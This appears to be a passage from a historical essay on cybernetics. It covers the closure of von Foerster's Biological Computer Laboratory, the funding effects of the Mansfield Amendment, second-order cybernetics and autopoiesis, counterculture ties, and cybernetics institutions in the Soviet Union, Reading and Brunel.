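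But these students took their degrees in older subjects. In its first decade the laboratory had almost no teaching duties, and students learned cybernetics through paid work on research projects. This was probably a good education, but it meant that the number of new cyberneticians depended on grants, and that the department would lose no enrolments if the laboratory closed.

Von Foerster began to teach more in the late 1960s, when students asked him for a course. *Heinz von Foerster's heuristics course* dates the course to 1968–69 and names the composer Herbert Brün and the biologist Humberto Maturana as his fellow teachers. The students had to produce something together, and they made *The Whole University Catalog*, which included a survey of its subscribers' interests and abilities. The 114 replies mentioned politics, Vietnam, "dope", LSD, sex and "finding Nirvana".

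Parents' groups protested. William Horsley, an Illinois state senator who led an investigation of campus unrest, called von Foerster to testify about what the senator considered "dirty, filthy material", according to Open Humanities Press' *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (2013). The administration tried to distance the university from the Catalog. Von Foerster recalled years later that only tenure had saved his job.

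Prutzer (2017), in *WUC, Page 15*, dates the start of the senator's investigation to the autumn of 1970. By then the laboratory had lost most of its grants, so the scandal cannot have caused that loss, though it may well have made the administration less willing to help.

### Twenty-five awards

Müller reprints the laboratory's own list of its 25 awards from 1958 to 1974. Seventeen came from the armed services: 15 from the Air Force, one from the Navy and one from the Army. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research made 11 of the 15 Air Force awards. The Public Health Service and the National Science Foundation made two awards each, and NASA, the Office of Education and two private foundations made one each.

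The list gives no sums, but it does give dates, which show how many awards the laboratory held at the beginning of each year:

| 1 January | 1960 | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 | 1971 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed services | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other sources | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the list is right, the laboratory had no military money for most of 1962 and relied on a health grant for research into white blood cells and a grant from the National Science Foundation. The list may be wrong about this, because the Navy's contract is listed as ending in July 1961, while Asaro writes that the Navy suddenly cancelled its support at the end of 1963.

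The Air Force funded Günther's work on many-valued logic from October 1962 to September 1970. When the funding ended, Günther turned to lecturing in Hamburg. He was 70 by then and might have retired anyway, but he said several times that he would have liked to return.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In Umpleby's account of what went wrong, which is the usual one, von Foerster said after the amendment took effect that research on cognition had no application to a military mission, and the laboratory became ineligible for Pentagon money.

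The amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, was one sentence in a defence bill that became law on 19 November 1969. *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the armed forces from spending the money it authorized on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The restriction covered only money for the fiscal year that ended in June 1970. On 7 October 1970, *Public Law 91-441* (1970) replaced it with a much weaker test, under which a project needed only "a potential relationship" to a military function or operation, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense.

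The dates do not fit the usual account very well. The laboratory held five military awards at the beginning of 1969. All five had run out by the end of September, before the law passed, and only two new ones had replaced them. Officials may have become cautious because they expected the law, but they could not yet have been applying it. In August 1970, von Foerster asked the Air Force to continue a grant for applying his theory of cognition to "man-machine systems". The Air Force agreed, evidently believing that his work could pass the law's test, and the grant ran until September 1972.

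Few researchers lost their money directly because of the amendment. Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, how the military had applied the amendment. *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, the office's June 1970 report, found that the services had reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. Of these, 220 were due to receive money that year, together worth about 2 per cent of the research budget. The Navy gave up a study of tooth decay, and the Air Force gave up one on violent protest.

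The indirect effects were probably larger. The Defense Department gave its reviewers no common guidance, and their decisions varied widely. Army headquarters, for example, reversed half of the 28 rejections its field offices had made. From December 1969, project managers also had to describe in writing how each project related to a military function. This gave officials with many proposals to choose from a good reason to avoid those whose military relevance was hardest to describe.

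The laboratory also lost its supporters at the Air Force. In *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, Müller traces the crisis to the closure of the Air Force office's Directorate of Information Sciences. The directorate's two most important officers were Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson. Swanson had close ties to von Foerster's circle and was planning a new centre for cognitive science at the University of Georgia, in which his group would take part.

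Ernst von Glasersfeld, who worked at Georgia on an Air Force contract, remembered how suddenly this funding ended. The two officers had told him that his contract would be renewed with more money. On 6 January 1970 he learned by telegram that there had been no money since December. He had three employees and did not know what to do.

Von Glasersfeld thought the Air Force had forced Wooster and Swanson out mainly because they were civilians. They left within weeks of the amendment, so it may have played some part. If so, it hurt the laboratory mostly by removing the people who understood its work, rather than by making the work illegal to fund.

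### Why the AI laboratories survived

The military also funded the leading AI laboratories, and they survived the amendment. Prutzer argues that this was because AI research met the law's requirement and the theoretical work at Illinois did not. But the funding agency seems to have mattered at least as much as the subject of the research. The AI laboratories depended on ARPA, which put its projects through fewer levels of review than the services did, read the law more broadly, and disqualified none of its projects.

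GAO questioned some of ARPA's decisions, including a project of nearly $9.6 million to develop computer methods for the behavioural sciences, which it thought might belong with the National Science Foundation. In the same period, von Foerster also proposed work on computers and human thought, and he requested far less money. ARPA funding might have supported his work for several more years, but he would have needed to interest the agency's managers while they were choosing their few large centres, which they had done long before 1970.

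### The failed proposals

The amendment helps explain why von Foerster needed a new funder, but not why he failed to find one. Congress had declared that the National Science Foundation should fund a larger share of basic research, and the foundation had asked for a bigger budget partly to take over good projects that the military dropped. The foundation had already supported von Foerster twice in the early 1960s.

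In July 1970 von Foerster wrote to Günther that he was in Washington almost every other week looking for new sources of money, while officials kept closing off the old ones. That month he and a colleague asked the Office of Education for $139,000 to continue a project on storing and retrieving information. The existing grant ended in August, and no new one followed. In October 1971 he applied to the National Science Foundation for money to plan "public cognitive computer systems".

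His largest request came in February 1972, when he and the educationist John Easley asked the foundation's new programme, Research Applied to National Needs (RANN), for $917,841 over four years. That was about $229,000 a year, more than three times what he had requested from the Air Force for the first year of the 1970 grant.

The projects of these years all aimed to give ordinary people access to what their society knew. A citizen would sit at a terminal near home and type a question in plain English. The system would reply with an answer, or with a question that led towards one, and would add the citizen's question to its stock of knowledge. The projects reminded Müller of early, non-commercial ideas for the internet.

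RANN did not fund the proposal. Umpleby says the people there did not know the history of cybernetics research or how to continue it. In June 1972 Weston asked the Air Force for $99,906 for a related project on information processing, but that request also failed.

The anonymous referees of the laboratory's proposals objected for different reasons. A specialist in the physiology of perception thought the proposed machines could not handle even the known range of human perception. A computer expert recommended another programming language. Another, probably a social scientist, doubted that a project about the nature of cognition would do society much good. In 1972 a referee who seemed to know the work at MIT found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction".

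Müller thinks these reactions show how precarious research across disciplines is, since each expert judged it by the standards of his own. This was clearly part of the problem, and the expert who made the suggestion about the programming language seems to have been asked the wrong question. But the physiologist and the referee from MIT's circle may have been right. Von Foerster told Müller that his group's chances of success had been "extremely good". The group had some interesting prototypes and a theory, and proposed to solve the problem in four years, but computer scientists needed several more decades to build a machine that could answer open questions in ordinary language.

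By August 1972 von Foerster was paying the laboratory's one remaining employee himself, and he told Günther he would send him a copy of the latest proposal when he could afford to make one. In May 1973 the last government office that had not yet refused him told him it did not intend to help. The POINT Foundation in San Francisco supported a final project, for which he had requested $16,000.

### One leader and no budget line

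In his later article, Müller attributes the laboratory's decline solely to a lack of funding. Lack of funding did contribute, but many laboratories lose a patron and survive. This one was unusually vulnerable because the university paid only a fraction of its costs, and even the secretary's salary came from research grants. The Mental Health Research Institute at Michigan could change its subject and continue because the state had helped to establish it. At Illinois, von Foerster had his own professorship, but the laboratory had no money of its own to cover gaps between grants.

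Von Foerster said that administrators had treated his laboratory as a "milking cow", presumably because universities keep part of each grant for overheads. When the grants stopped, the administrators had little to gain from keeping it open.

The laboratory also depended heavily on von Foerster. Maturana could not remember anything like a laboratory meeting. Von Foerster visited the separate groups and understood them all, but they did not all understand each other, and Müller found the same pattern in their citations. Such an arrangement can produce good work for years, but it made von Foerster very difficult to replace, and there was no successor when he retired.

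The effect of the laboratory's change in interests is harder to judge. In the early years it built machines and studied blood cells. From the mid-1960s von Foerster became more interested in how anyone comes to know anything and in the role of the observer. Fewer of the group's publications had an immediate use, while his colleagues in electrical engineering valued practical and commercial results. But the Air Force had supported Günther's logic for eight years, so abstraction alone cannot have ended its support. The change probably did more damage after 1970, when von Foerster had to persuade strangers, because a working machine like the Numarete would have been easier to show them than a theory of knowledge.

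Most likely, the laboratory first lost the officials who trusted it, then failed to persuade sceptical referees, and had no university budget to support it in the meantime. The amendment contributed to the loss of those officials and perhaps caused it. A curriculum with regular enrolments would not have replaced the grants, but it would have given the department a reason to keep a few cyberneticians on its payroll.

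### The closure

Von Foerster told his wife in 1973 that he did not want to spend his last working years teaching basic electrical engineering. In June 1974 he asked to retire. When he told Edward Jordan, the head of his department, that summer, he thought he heard Jordan sigh with relief. Von Foerster still had 12 graduate students, and the department gave him a large room in which to see them.

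Writers date the end of the laboratory anywhere from 1974 to 1976, partly because they mean different events. In 1974 von Foerster asked to retire and the last grant ran out. Open Humanities Press says the laboratory shut down its functions in the summer of 1975, and Hutchinson also dates its end to that year. Müller says it was fully wound down, even for doctoral students who had not finished, two years after the retirement request, which gives 1976. The university's Distributed Museum page, *Heinz von Foerster*, dates both the laboratory's end and his retirement to 1976.

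Before the Biological Computer Laboratory closed, its staff sent its papers to the archives and offered its instruments to other laboratories. Kenneth Wilson published its collected works on microfiche in 1976. According to a report that Müller cites, nobody at the university remembered the laboratory ten years after it closed.

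## Second-order cybernetics and its ties to the counterculture

The Biological Computer Laboratory's last grant paid for *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, a collage of some 500 pages that von Foerster's students at Illinois put together. In 1974, at a meeting of the American Society for Cybernetics in Philadelphia, von Foerster introduced the term "second-order cybernetics" for the study of the observer as part of the system observed. Its supporters kept the name cybernetics in use after the laboratory closed, and some of them found new readers in the counterculture. Little evidence supports later writers' suggestion that these ties took cybernetics out of mainstream science.

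### Observers and their purposes

Mead had asked systems theorists to apply their ideas to themselves as early as December 1955. At one of the founding meetings of the general systems society, she suggested that the members use their theory to decide what kind of society they wanted, how large it should be and how it should grow. Sweeting (2025) reports in *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes* that they laughed, and traces her idea to a letter that Bateson probably sent her from Ceylon in 1944. Bateson was planning a school of anthropology and worried that too many newcomers at once would destroy its way of thinking.

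Mead repeated her proposal to the American Society for Cybernetics in 1967. She gave the talk no title and could not be reached on fieldwork, so von Foerster, who was editing the proceedings, called it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics". He later used the same title for his students' book and the printed version of his own 1974 talk. Mead had wanted the members to plan a society, but von Foerster was more interested in what it means to observe.

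In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1979) defined first-order cybernetics as the cybernetics of observed systems and second-order cybernetics as "the cybernetics of observing systems". He linked this to Pask's distinction between work in which the observer states the system's purpose and work in which he states his own. An engineer who says that a thermostat is there to keep a room at 20 degrees is doing first-order cybernetics. If he also explains why he is studying the heating, perhaps because he pays the bill, he is doing second-order cybernetics. Taylor had objected in 1950 that nobody could identify a machine's goal without relying on human purposes. Second-order cyberneticians could accept this objection because they made those purposes part of their subject.

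Von Foerster's first argument for including the observer attacked objectivity, which he took to be the rule that an observer's properties must not enter the description of what he observes. He called the rule nonsense because nobody can describe anything without properties such as senses and a language. He gave a second argument to an audience of family therapists in Paris. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1991) pointed out that people need brains to write theories of the brain, so a complete theory of the brain must also account for the writing of that theory.

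Von Foerster's first argument proves less than he claimed. A description needs an observer, but that doesn't mean the observer has to appear in it. Two people with different eyes and different languages can read a thermometer and write down the same number, and scientists usually mean this kind of agreement when they call a result objective. Von Foerster's own example was that when a man calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about the man and very little about the painting. The example is persuasive because observers disagree so much about obscenity, but it is hard to extend to temperature.

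The argument about the brain is stronger, since a theory of all human thought must also explain its author's thinking. But this requirement applies only to a complete theory, and a physiologist who studies reflexes in a cat's leg can ignore it.

Von Foerster also had a moral reason. He thought that people who claim only to report facts or follow orders are avoiding responsibility for their choices. Klaus Krippendorff, who had heard Mead's talk, thought von Foerster still concentrated too much on the individual observer. Krippendorff understood Mead to be asking cyberneticians to take responsibility for how their systems were changing society.

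### The lack of tests

Von Foerster reported in his 1974 talk that the essential mathematics for a theory of the observer already existed. One part was a calculus of infinite recursions, in which an operation acts again and again on its own result. For example, take any number, halve it and add 1, then do the same to the answer:

| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
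| 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| −6 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both rows approach 2, and so does every other starting number. Von Foerster suggested that the stable objects people perceive form in a similar way, as people repeatedly act and sense the results. The arithmetic is correct, but testing the idea would require finding out which operation a person performs when she looks at a chair. Von Bertalanffy's growth equation, which also reached one value from many starting points, had the same weakness.

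The most serious objection to second-order cybernetics is that it yields no tests or devices. Wiener and Bigelow could compare their predictor's errors with those of a rival, and anyone could put objects on the Numarete and check its count. It is hard to think of a similar test of whether a scientist was right to include herself in her description. A defender could reply, rightly it seems, that von Foerster was recommending an attitude to science rather than a hypothesis. But a funding agency would still have had no obvious way to tell good work of this kind from bad.

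### Autopoiesis

Humberto Maturana and his former student Francisco Varela developed a more definite theory. Maturana had helped to show that a frog's eye sorts what it sees before it signals the brain. In an interview quoted in Gaian Systems' *CCI 1.1. Introduction to the Cybernetic Countercultures Intensive*, he recalled telling his audience at Illinois in 1968 that information "is a useless notion in biology". In 1970 von Foerster wrote that the environment contains no information, which contradicted much of what McCulloch had reported as the Macy group's main finding. Maturana and von Foerster were partly right, because a black speck signals food only to an animal with the right kind of eye. But a physiologist can still use Shannon's mathematics to measure how reliably the frog's cells respond to specks.

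Maturana and Varela called their theory autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system, such as a living cell, continually makes its own parts, including the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. By contrast, a car factory makes cars rather than more factories, as *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) puts it. A virus is not autopoietic either, because it relies on the cell it infects to make its protein coat.

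The simplest autopoietic system needs only two reactions. The first takes a nutrient that has passed through a membrane and turns it into more membrane, and the second breaks the membrane down. If the first makes 100 molecules a second and the second destroys 100, the system keeps its size. If the first makes 110 instead, the system grows and may eventually divide. If it makes only 90, the system shrinks and disappears.

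Leading journals rejected the first long manuscript on autopoiesis. Von Foerster then helped Varela publish a paper in *BioSystems*, according to Gaian Systems' *Francisco Varela in the Systems Counterculture*. *Autopoiesis* (1974), by Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, illustrated the theory with a computer simulation of a minimal case. The model needed a correction in 1997, according to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), but it started a small branch of research into artificial life. By 2001 chemists had built a version of the two-reaction system from bubbles of a soap-like substance, and could make it hold steady, grow or decay.

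The objection about tests and devices is therefore unfair to autopoiesis. These experiments give less support to the rest of second-order cybernetics, because a chemist can measure how fast a bubble grows without describing herself. *Autopoiesis and Natural Drift* (2004) reports that autopoiesis strongly influenced parts of theoretical biology, artificial life and cognitive science, but had no comparable effect on mainstream biology. Biologists in the 1970s were focused on DNA, and the definition of autopoiesis mentioned neither DNA nor reproduction.

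### The Whole Earth Catalog and the POINT Foundation

Stewart Brand, a writer and publisher in California, published the first *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968. It reviewed books and tools for people who wanted to educate themselves and live more independently, many of them in communes. It opened with a section called "Understanding Whole Systems", and the first issue reviewed books by Wiener and Ashby. In *How cybernetics connects computing, counterculture, and design*, Dubberly and Pangaro (2015) suggest that the catalog's book list would still suit a graduate seminar on systems and design.

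Von Foerster's connection with Brand began around 1970. Brand and his usual reviewers could not make sense of *Laws of Form*, a book of logic by George Spencer-Brown, and von Foerster reviewed it for them. Brand later remembered that Bateson had introduced the two men, but the historian Bruce Clarke thinks they began writing to each other after von Foerster sent Brand the *Whole University Catalog*, made by von Foerster's students. Clarke's version fits the dates better, since Brand credited his enthusiasm for Bateson to a book that came out in 1972.

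Bateson's *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972) collected his essays on anthropology, psychiatry, evolution and the theory of knowledge. Brand endorsed the book and wrote a long article about Bateson. He reprinted it in *II Cybernetic Frontiers* (1974) with another article, on programmers who spent their nights playing a computer game at Stanford. That year Brand also started a magazine, *CoEvolution Quarterly*, in which Bateson became the leading figure. Bateson taught workshops at a retreat on the California coast. *Remembering Gregory Bateson* describes one that its author attended with John Lilly, known for his research on dolphins, and about a dozen others.

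Bateson's cybernetics was far removed from the field's early work on anti-aircraft guns. He told Brand that the engineers' habit of thinking in inputs and outputs was "monstrously bad", because it divided a system that was really circular. Brand responded that mysticism, mood and paradox could be rigorous, and that cybernetics was the most powerful tool for understanding them. This might have excited readers of the *Catalog*, but electrical engineers would probably have wanted an example.

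The counterculture also provided a little money. Brand's POINT Foundation, which gave away the profits of *The Last Whole Earth Catalog*, granted von Foerster $10,000, less than he had asked for, to produce his students' book. The grant was about 1 per cent of his largest request to the National Science Foundation and could not have kept a laboratory open.

### Whether these ties cost cybernetics its standing

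Writers often claim that second-order cybernetics and the counterculture led the field out of science. *Gaian Systems* describes the ideas of 1970 as a "non-stop ticket departing the scientific mainstream". Dubberly and Pangaro write that a turn away from mainstream science became a turn toward the counterculture, and that cybernetics "peaked about 1970 and crashed". These writers admire the people involved. They describe changes in the field's ideas and the people it associated with, but neither work identifies a grant, job or journal article that anyone lost because of the *Whole Earth Catalog*.

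The best direct evidence that ties to the counterculture did damage is the Illinois state senator's attack on the *Whole University Catalog*, which embarrassed the university. The attack shows that the counterculture could cause political trouble, but it is weak evidence of what scientists thought. The referees Müller quotes, whose comments he found in von Foerster's files, objected to the proposed research itself rather than to von Foerster's connections.

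Von Foerster's manner probably put some scientists off. In his 1974 talk, he illustrated how people fail to see what they cannot explain by citing Don Juan, the Yaqui teacher in Carlos Castaneda's popular books, whom critics came to regard as Castaneda's invention. But he was speaking to a friendly audience, and his laboratory had already lost its government grants.

Cybernetics had lost much of its standing before its ties to the counterculture formed. In 1967 Mead recalled that the Macy group had hoped for real interdisciplinary research. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she said (American Society for Cybernetics, *A quote from Margaret Mead's 1967 'Cybernetics of Cybernetics'*). Most of the military awards at von Foerster's laboratory had run out before he reviewed *Laws of Form* for Brand. The journals that rejected autopoiesis did so before *CoEvolution Quarterly* existed. The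 POINT grant came when von Foerster had almost no other source of funding.

Second-order cybernetics itself is harder to rule out, on dates alone, as a cause of the field's lost funding. Von Foerster's turn toward the theory of knowledge began in the mid-1960s, before he lost his grants. Ranulph Glanville, in *The purpose of cybernetics*, dates the formation of second-order cybernetics to roughly 1968 to 1975, "a strange stage" in the field's history. Because the theory took shape while the field was losing its money, the effects of the theory and of the lost funding are hard to separate.

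### The American Society for Cybernetics

The American Society for Cybernetics offers a rare chance to quantify the doctrine's effect. It began as a lunch club in Washington. The six participants Umpleby names include Jack Ford of the CIA, Paul Henshaw of the Atomic Energy Commission, a lawyer, and employees of IBM and the computer maker Univac. After John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign led to talk of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, people in Washington soon began to talk of a "cybernetics gap" too. The club founded the society in 1964 at the Cosmos Club, and a National Science Foundation grant helped the society start the *Journal of Cybernetics*.

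In the early 1970s the officers of the American Society for Cybernetics quarrelled with the publisher of its journal and lost in arbitration. The journal continued without the society and printed mostly engineering articles, just as cyberneticians were moving toward biology and the social sciences. Then the officers in Washington quarrelled among themselves. A rival American Cybernetics Association started in Philadelphia, and the older society held no meetings in the late 1970s. The two groups reunited a few years later under the older society's name and the newer one's by-laws.

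A second National Science Foundation grant helped revive the society. Umpleby used it to let cyberneticians and systems theorists exchange messages by computer for three years, over slow modems and expensive telephone lines. When the money ran out, the universities would not pay the charges. But the discussions had made Umpleby known well enough that the members elected him president. The society began holding conferences again and renewed its connection with its former journal.

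Even so, the society usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987, at a conference in St. Gallen, Switzerland, the members decided to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics. Umpleby says this reduced the membership to about 100. If the society had close to 400 members before the decision, it lost three-quarters of them, but he gives no yearly counts, so the fall may have been smaller. He was a leading supporter of second-order cybernetics, so he had little reason to exaggerate the damage.

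The figures are good evidence that narrowing the subject drove members away, but poor evidence about the counterculture. The drop came more than ten years after the POINT grant, and people may have left simply because the society no longer covered their kind of work. The quarrels of the 1970s also had little to do with observers. Mead had asked the founders how many members they wanted and from which groups. Twenty years later the members had in effect decided which groups to draw from, apparently without planning for how many members the society would have.

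### Therapists, sociologists and designers

Second-order cybernetics did better outside the society. After von Foerster retired to California, he exchanged ideas with Paul Watzlawick and John Weakland at the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto, and his work began to influence family therapy. Second-order cybernetics suited therapists because they are part of what they observe. For example, a therapist who asks a boy in front of his parents why he is angry changes how the family is talking. Von Foerster told therapists in Paris that people who see themselves as outside observers tell others "Thou shalt", while participants can only tell themselves "I shall". Umpleby calls the effect on family therapy significant, but gives no evidence on whether patients did better.

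The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann took up autopoiesis in a 1984 book on social systems. He treated a society as a network of communications that produce further communications, much as a cell's reactions produce the molecules for further reactions. Other scholars applied the idea to law and literature. Varela thought this stretched the language too far, because a human group has no physical boundary like a cell's membrane. Maturana was more open to the extension. Luhmann's readers could use the idea without settling the dispute, and a working group on sociocybernetics formed within the International Sociological Association.

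Designers drew on both first-order and second-order cybernetics. The architect Christopher Alexander based much of his 1964 book on Ashby's account of adaptation, and Charles Owen built on Alexander's work in courses that ran for more than thirty years at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Alexander's book came out ten years before von Foerster named second-order cybernetics, so the credit for its success goes to Ashby. Horst Rittel, who had taught cybernetics in Germany before moving to Berkeley, was closer to von Foerster in his thinking. He described design as an argument among people who disagree about what the problem is, and he called the hardest cases "wicked problems". Pangaro, who has also taught design, became president of the American Society for Cybernetics in 2021 and set its members to work on a list of "wicked challenges".

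## Countries and universities that gave cybernetics institutes and departments

The Soviet Union opened six institutes of cybernetics in 1965, roughly doubling its total, according to the CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966). American cyberneticians at the time had one laboratory in Illinois and a new society. A few universities elsewhere also created departments of cybernetics, some of which still exist. We can use these cases to check what a cybernetics institution needed to last.

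### From pseudoscience to state science

The Soviet press at first denounced cybernetics. The standard history, Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), follows the subject from "reactionary pseudoscience" to official favour and then to a passing fashion. Gerovitch's Nautilus article *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) traces the campaign against it to one journalist, Boris Agapov, who in May 1950 needed an anti-American story and found a computer on the cover of *Time*. Agapov had not read Wiener's book. Soviet libraries then withdrew the book, so later critics mostly copied him and each other.

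The armed forces were building computers all the while. Their engineers avoided words that might arouse suspicion, writing "the statistical theory of electrical signal transmission with noise" instead of "information theory."

The Soviet campaign against cybernetics produced only about ten publications. Peters (2012) argues in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* that it stemmed largely from anti-Americanism and had hardly anything to do with cybernetics itself. This probably made the campaign easier to reverse, because no rival scientists had built careers on rejecting cybernetics, as Trofim Lysenko's followers had on rejecting genetics.

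In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, a young military engineer, found Wiener's *Cybernetics* in a secret library. He took the idea to his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, and they drafted an article defending cybernetics. They also recruited Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician whom critics would hesitate to attack because he had worked on the Soviet atomic bomb. The editors of the leading philosophy journal agreed to print the article if the Communist Party approved. Party officials told the three men to give public lectures first, and the article appeared in the summer of 1955, two years after Stalin's death.

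Kitov and his co-authors put the computer at the centre of cybernetics, where Wiener had put the self-correcting machine. This tied the subject to equipment the state already wanted. The journal printed their article next to a defence of cybernetics by Ernest Kolman, a philosopher who had long denounced unorthodox mathematicians. Kolman had argued in a lecture that the capitalists would hardly pay for institutes and congresses on cybernetics if it were nonsense.

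### Berg's council

In April 1959 the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a Council on Cybernetics under Axel Berg, an engineer and admiral who had been a deputy minister of defence. The council was most useful for protecting genetics, structural linguistics and mathematical economics, which Stalin's officials had suppressed. Researchers could now pursue them as biological, linguistic and economic cybernetics. In 1961 the Party's new programme named cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism.

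The council could also get the government to act, through a channel that no American cybernetician had. In 1961 some Soviet psychologists and educators came home from a UNESCO meeting convinced that the country needed teaching machines, on which it had done no research. They persuaded the council's psychology section, the council sent a recommendation to the state committee for science, and a minister ordered research programmes. The CIA thought that several other techniques of scientific management had reached Soviet officials by the same route.

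The new institutes at Yerevan and Baku were reorganized computer centres, and the one in Leningrad studied society and did not have cybernetics in its name. But the institutes did get staff and work to do. The Baku institute was to have 14 laboratories and concentrate on the local oil and petrochemical industry. Four new journals also began in 1965.

The most important institute was in Kiev, where the mathematician Viktor Glushkov took over a computing centre and turned it into an Institute of Cybernetics. In September 1965 the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences finished plans for a centre around it, with an experimental factory, training for specialists and housing for 6,000 people. Glushkov also edited an *Encyclopedia of Cybernetics*, published in 1973, with more than 1,700 articles by some 600 authors from 102 institutions.

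### What state support cost

Official favour did not always bring money. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute opened in Moscow in 1963 to plan a computer network to run the whole economy. According to Gerovitch's essay for Baltic Worlds, *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), the institute at first had a few rooms and no computer. In 1967 it got a slow, unreliable one, which the staff had to install in a local high school. The institute did not get its own building until the mid-1970s. Lyapunov tried to found a central institute of cybernetics in Moscow but gave up when Khrushchev refused to build any more scientific institutes in the capital.

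The economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share the network it was building for itself. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for, while the economists got none. "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money," it added. Officials in the civilian ministries resisted because a network for planning the economy would have taken decisions away from them. They delayed the reform with reviews and reorganizations until it stopped.

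In the 1970s the government computerized management, but each ministry built its own incompatible system. Nautilus reports that the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. This two-hundredfold rise is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing. The story that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to make a flat iron is more plausible.

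Support also led people to use the name "cybernetics" so widely that it meant very little. The council started with eight sections and by 1967 had about fifteen, including chemistry, transport and law. Leading members could not agree on what these fields had in common. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought cybernetics was about information, while Lyapunov based it on set theory and others on networks of causes or algebraic logic. In 1962 a conference of about a thousand specialists settled on defining it broadly, as a science that "deals with the purposeful control of complex dynamic systems".

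In 1964 one member, Igor Poletaev, who had written a book on information theory, complained that cybernetics was losing any subject of its own and turning into a science of all sciences. Another member, the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, once put a letter in the wrong envelope and called the mix-up "a complete cybernetics".

Peters thinks the institutions grew larger than their ideas could support. By the 1970s the sections had little in common except the name and an interest in computer models, and in the 1980s "informatics" replaced "cybernetics" as the name. The protection the name offered also mattered less after Lysenko lost his power in the mid-1960s, because geneticists could then openly call themselves geneticists.

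Soviet cybernetics had four of the five marks of an established field: paid posts, a supply of trained specialists, renewable money and, for about twenty years, a name that people were eager to use. It lacked the fifth, shared standards of good work. Berg could give a section to any group that asked for one, but this did not help a chemist judge a paper on legal cybernetics. American cybernetics lacked both shared standards and the money, so more generous funding in the United States might well have produced a bigger field whose members still had trouble agreeing on what it was.

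Peters declines to call the Soviet experience with cybernetics a success or a failure, since nobody knows how Soviet science would have done without it. He sees it as a normal case of Soviet innovation, which often began well and then stagnated. Politics mattered in East Germany as well as in Moscow. The introduction to Segal's *The Introduction of Cybernetics in the GDR* (2021) links the stifling of cybernetics there to the return of a more conservative Soviet bureaucracy in 1964.

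Two of the Soviet bodies have lasted. Glushkov's institute in Kiev survived his death in 1982 and the end of the Soviet Union, and is now named after him. The Academy's council, which once coordinated thousands of specialists, still has an address in Moscow, and Math-Net.Ru's *Science Counsil RAS on Complex Problem 'Cybernetics' RAS, Russia* lists 20 people there.

### Reading and Brunel

Britain had at least two university departments of cybernetics, so people in the field did not all depend on hospital jobs and consulting fees. Peter Fellgett, an astronomer and instrument designer, became professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in the mid-1960s. Kevin Warwick, Reading's best-known later professor of cybernetics, had a chip implanted in his arm in 1998 and attracted much publicity.

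The University of Reading offered an ordinary undergraduate degree in cybernetics, which American cyberneticians lacked. *BSc Cybernetics* (2016), the university's course description for students who entered in 2014, describes a three-year degree accredited by two professional bodies, one for engineers and one for specialists in measurement and control. The university still used Wiener's definition of the subject, but graduates could present themselves to employers as control engineers.

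By then cybernetics belonged to a School of Systems Engineering, together with computer science and electronics. In February 2015 the university ordered a review of the school. Times Higher Education's *University of Reading announces restructure for systems engineering* (2015) reports that the reviewers found "elements of world-class research" but were disappointed by the school's result in the national assessment of research. The school also had too few applicants and a deficit of almost £2 million, according to StuRents' *University of Reading Shuts Down School of Systems Engineering* (2015). Nearly 60 per cent of its undergraduates were taking computer science, and the rest were spread across all its other undergraduate courses, including cybernetics.

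In July 2015 the University of Reading's council voted to close the school by the autumn of 2016 (University of Reading, *Major reorganisation of Systems Engineering activity approved*, 2015). Computer science became a separate department, which the university expected to make a "rapid financial surplus" after the split. Some of the engineers moved to a new department within biological sciences. The BSc in cybernetics took no new students from 2016.

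Reading University was cutting several courses that recruited badly, and cybernetics was one of them. BBC News' *Reading University Systems Engineering School to close* also lists electronic engineering, robotics and artificial intelligence among the closed degrees. Those names were not out of date in 2015, so the old-fashioned name "cybernetics" is not a good explanation for the closure.

Brunel University, in west London, had a smaller and more adventurous department. Its professor was Frank George, a prolific writer on cybernetics. In the memoir *Frank George*, his colleague Elstob (1998) recalls working on one of George's research projects in about 1970. The government and the computer maker ICL paid for the project, which studied how engineers diagnosed faults in computers. Elstob became a lecturer in the department in 1972. Gordon Pask also held a chair of cybernetics at Brunel, from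 1969 until he died, according to MacTutor's *Andrew Gordon Speedie Pask*. His company could not award degrees, but he could supervise degree students through Brunel.

Several of these students stayed in the field, and Brunel produced more successors than the Macy conferences did. Ranulph Glanville and Paul Pangaro both took doctorates at Brunel under Pask and later became presidents of the American Society for Cybernetics.

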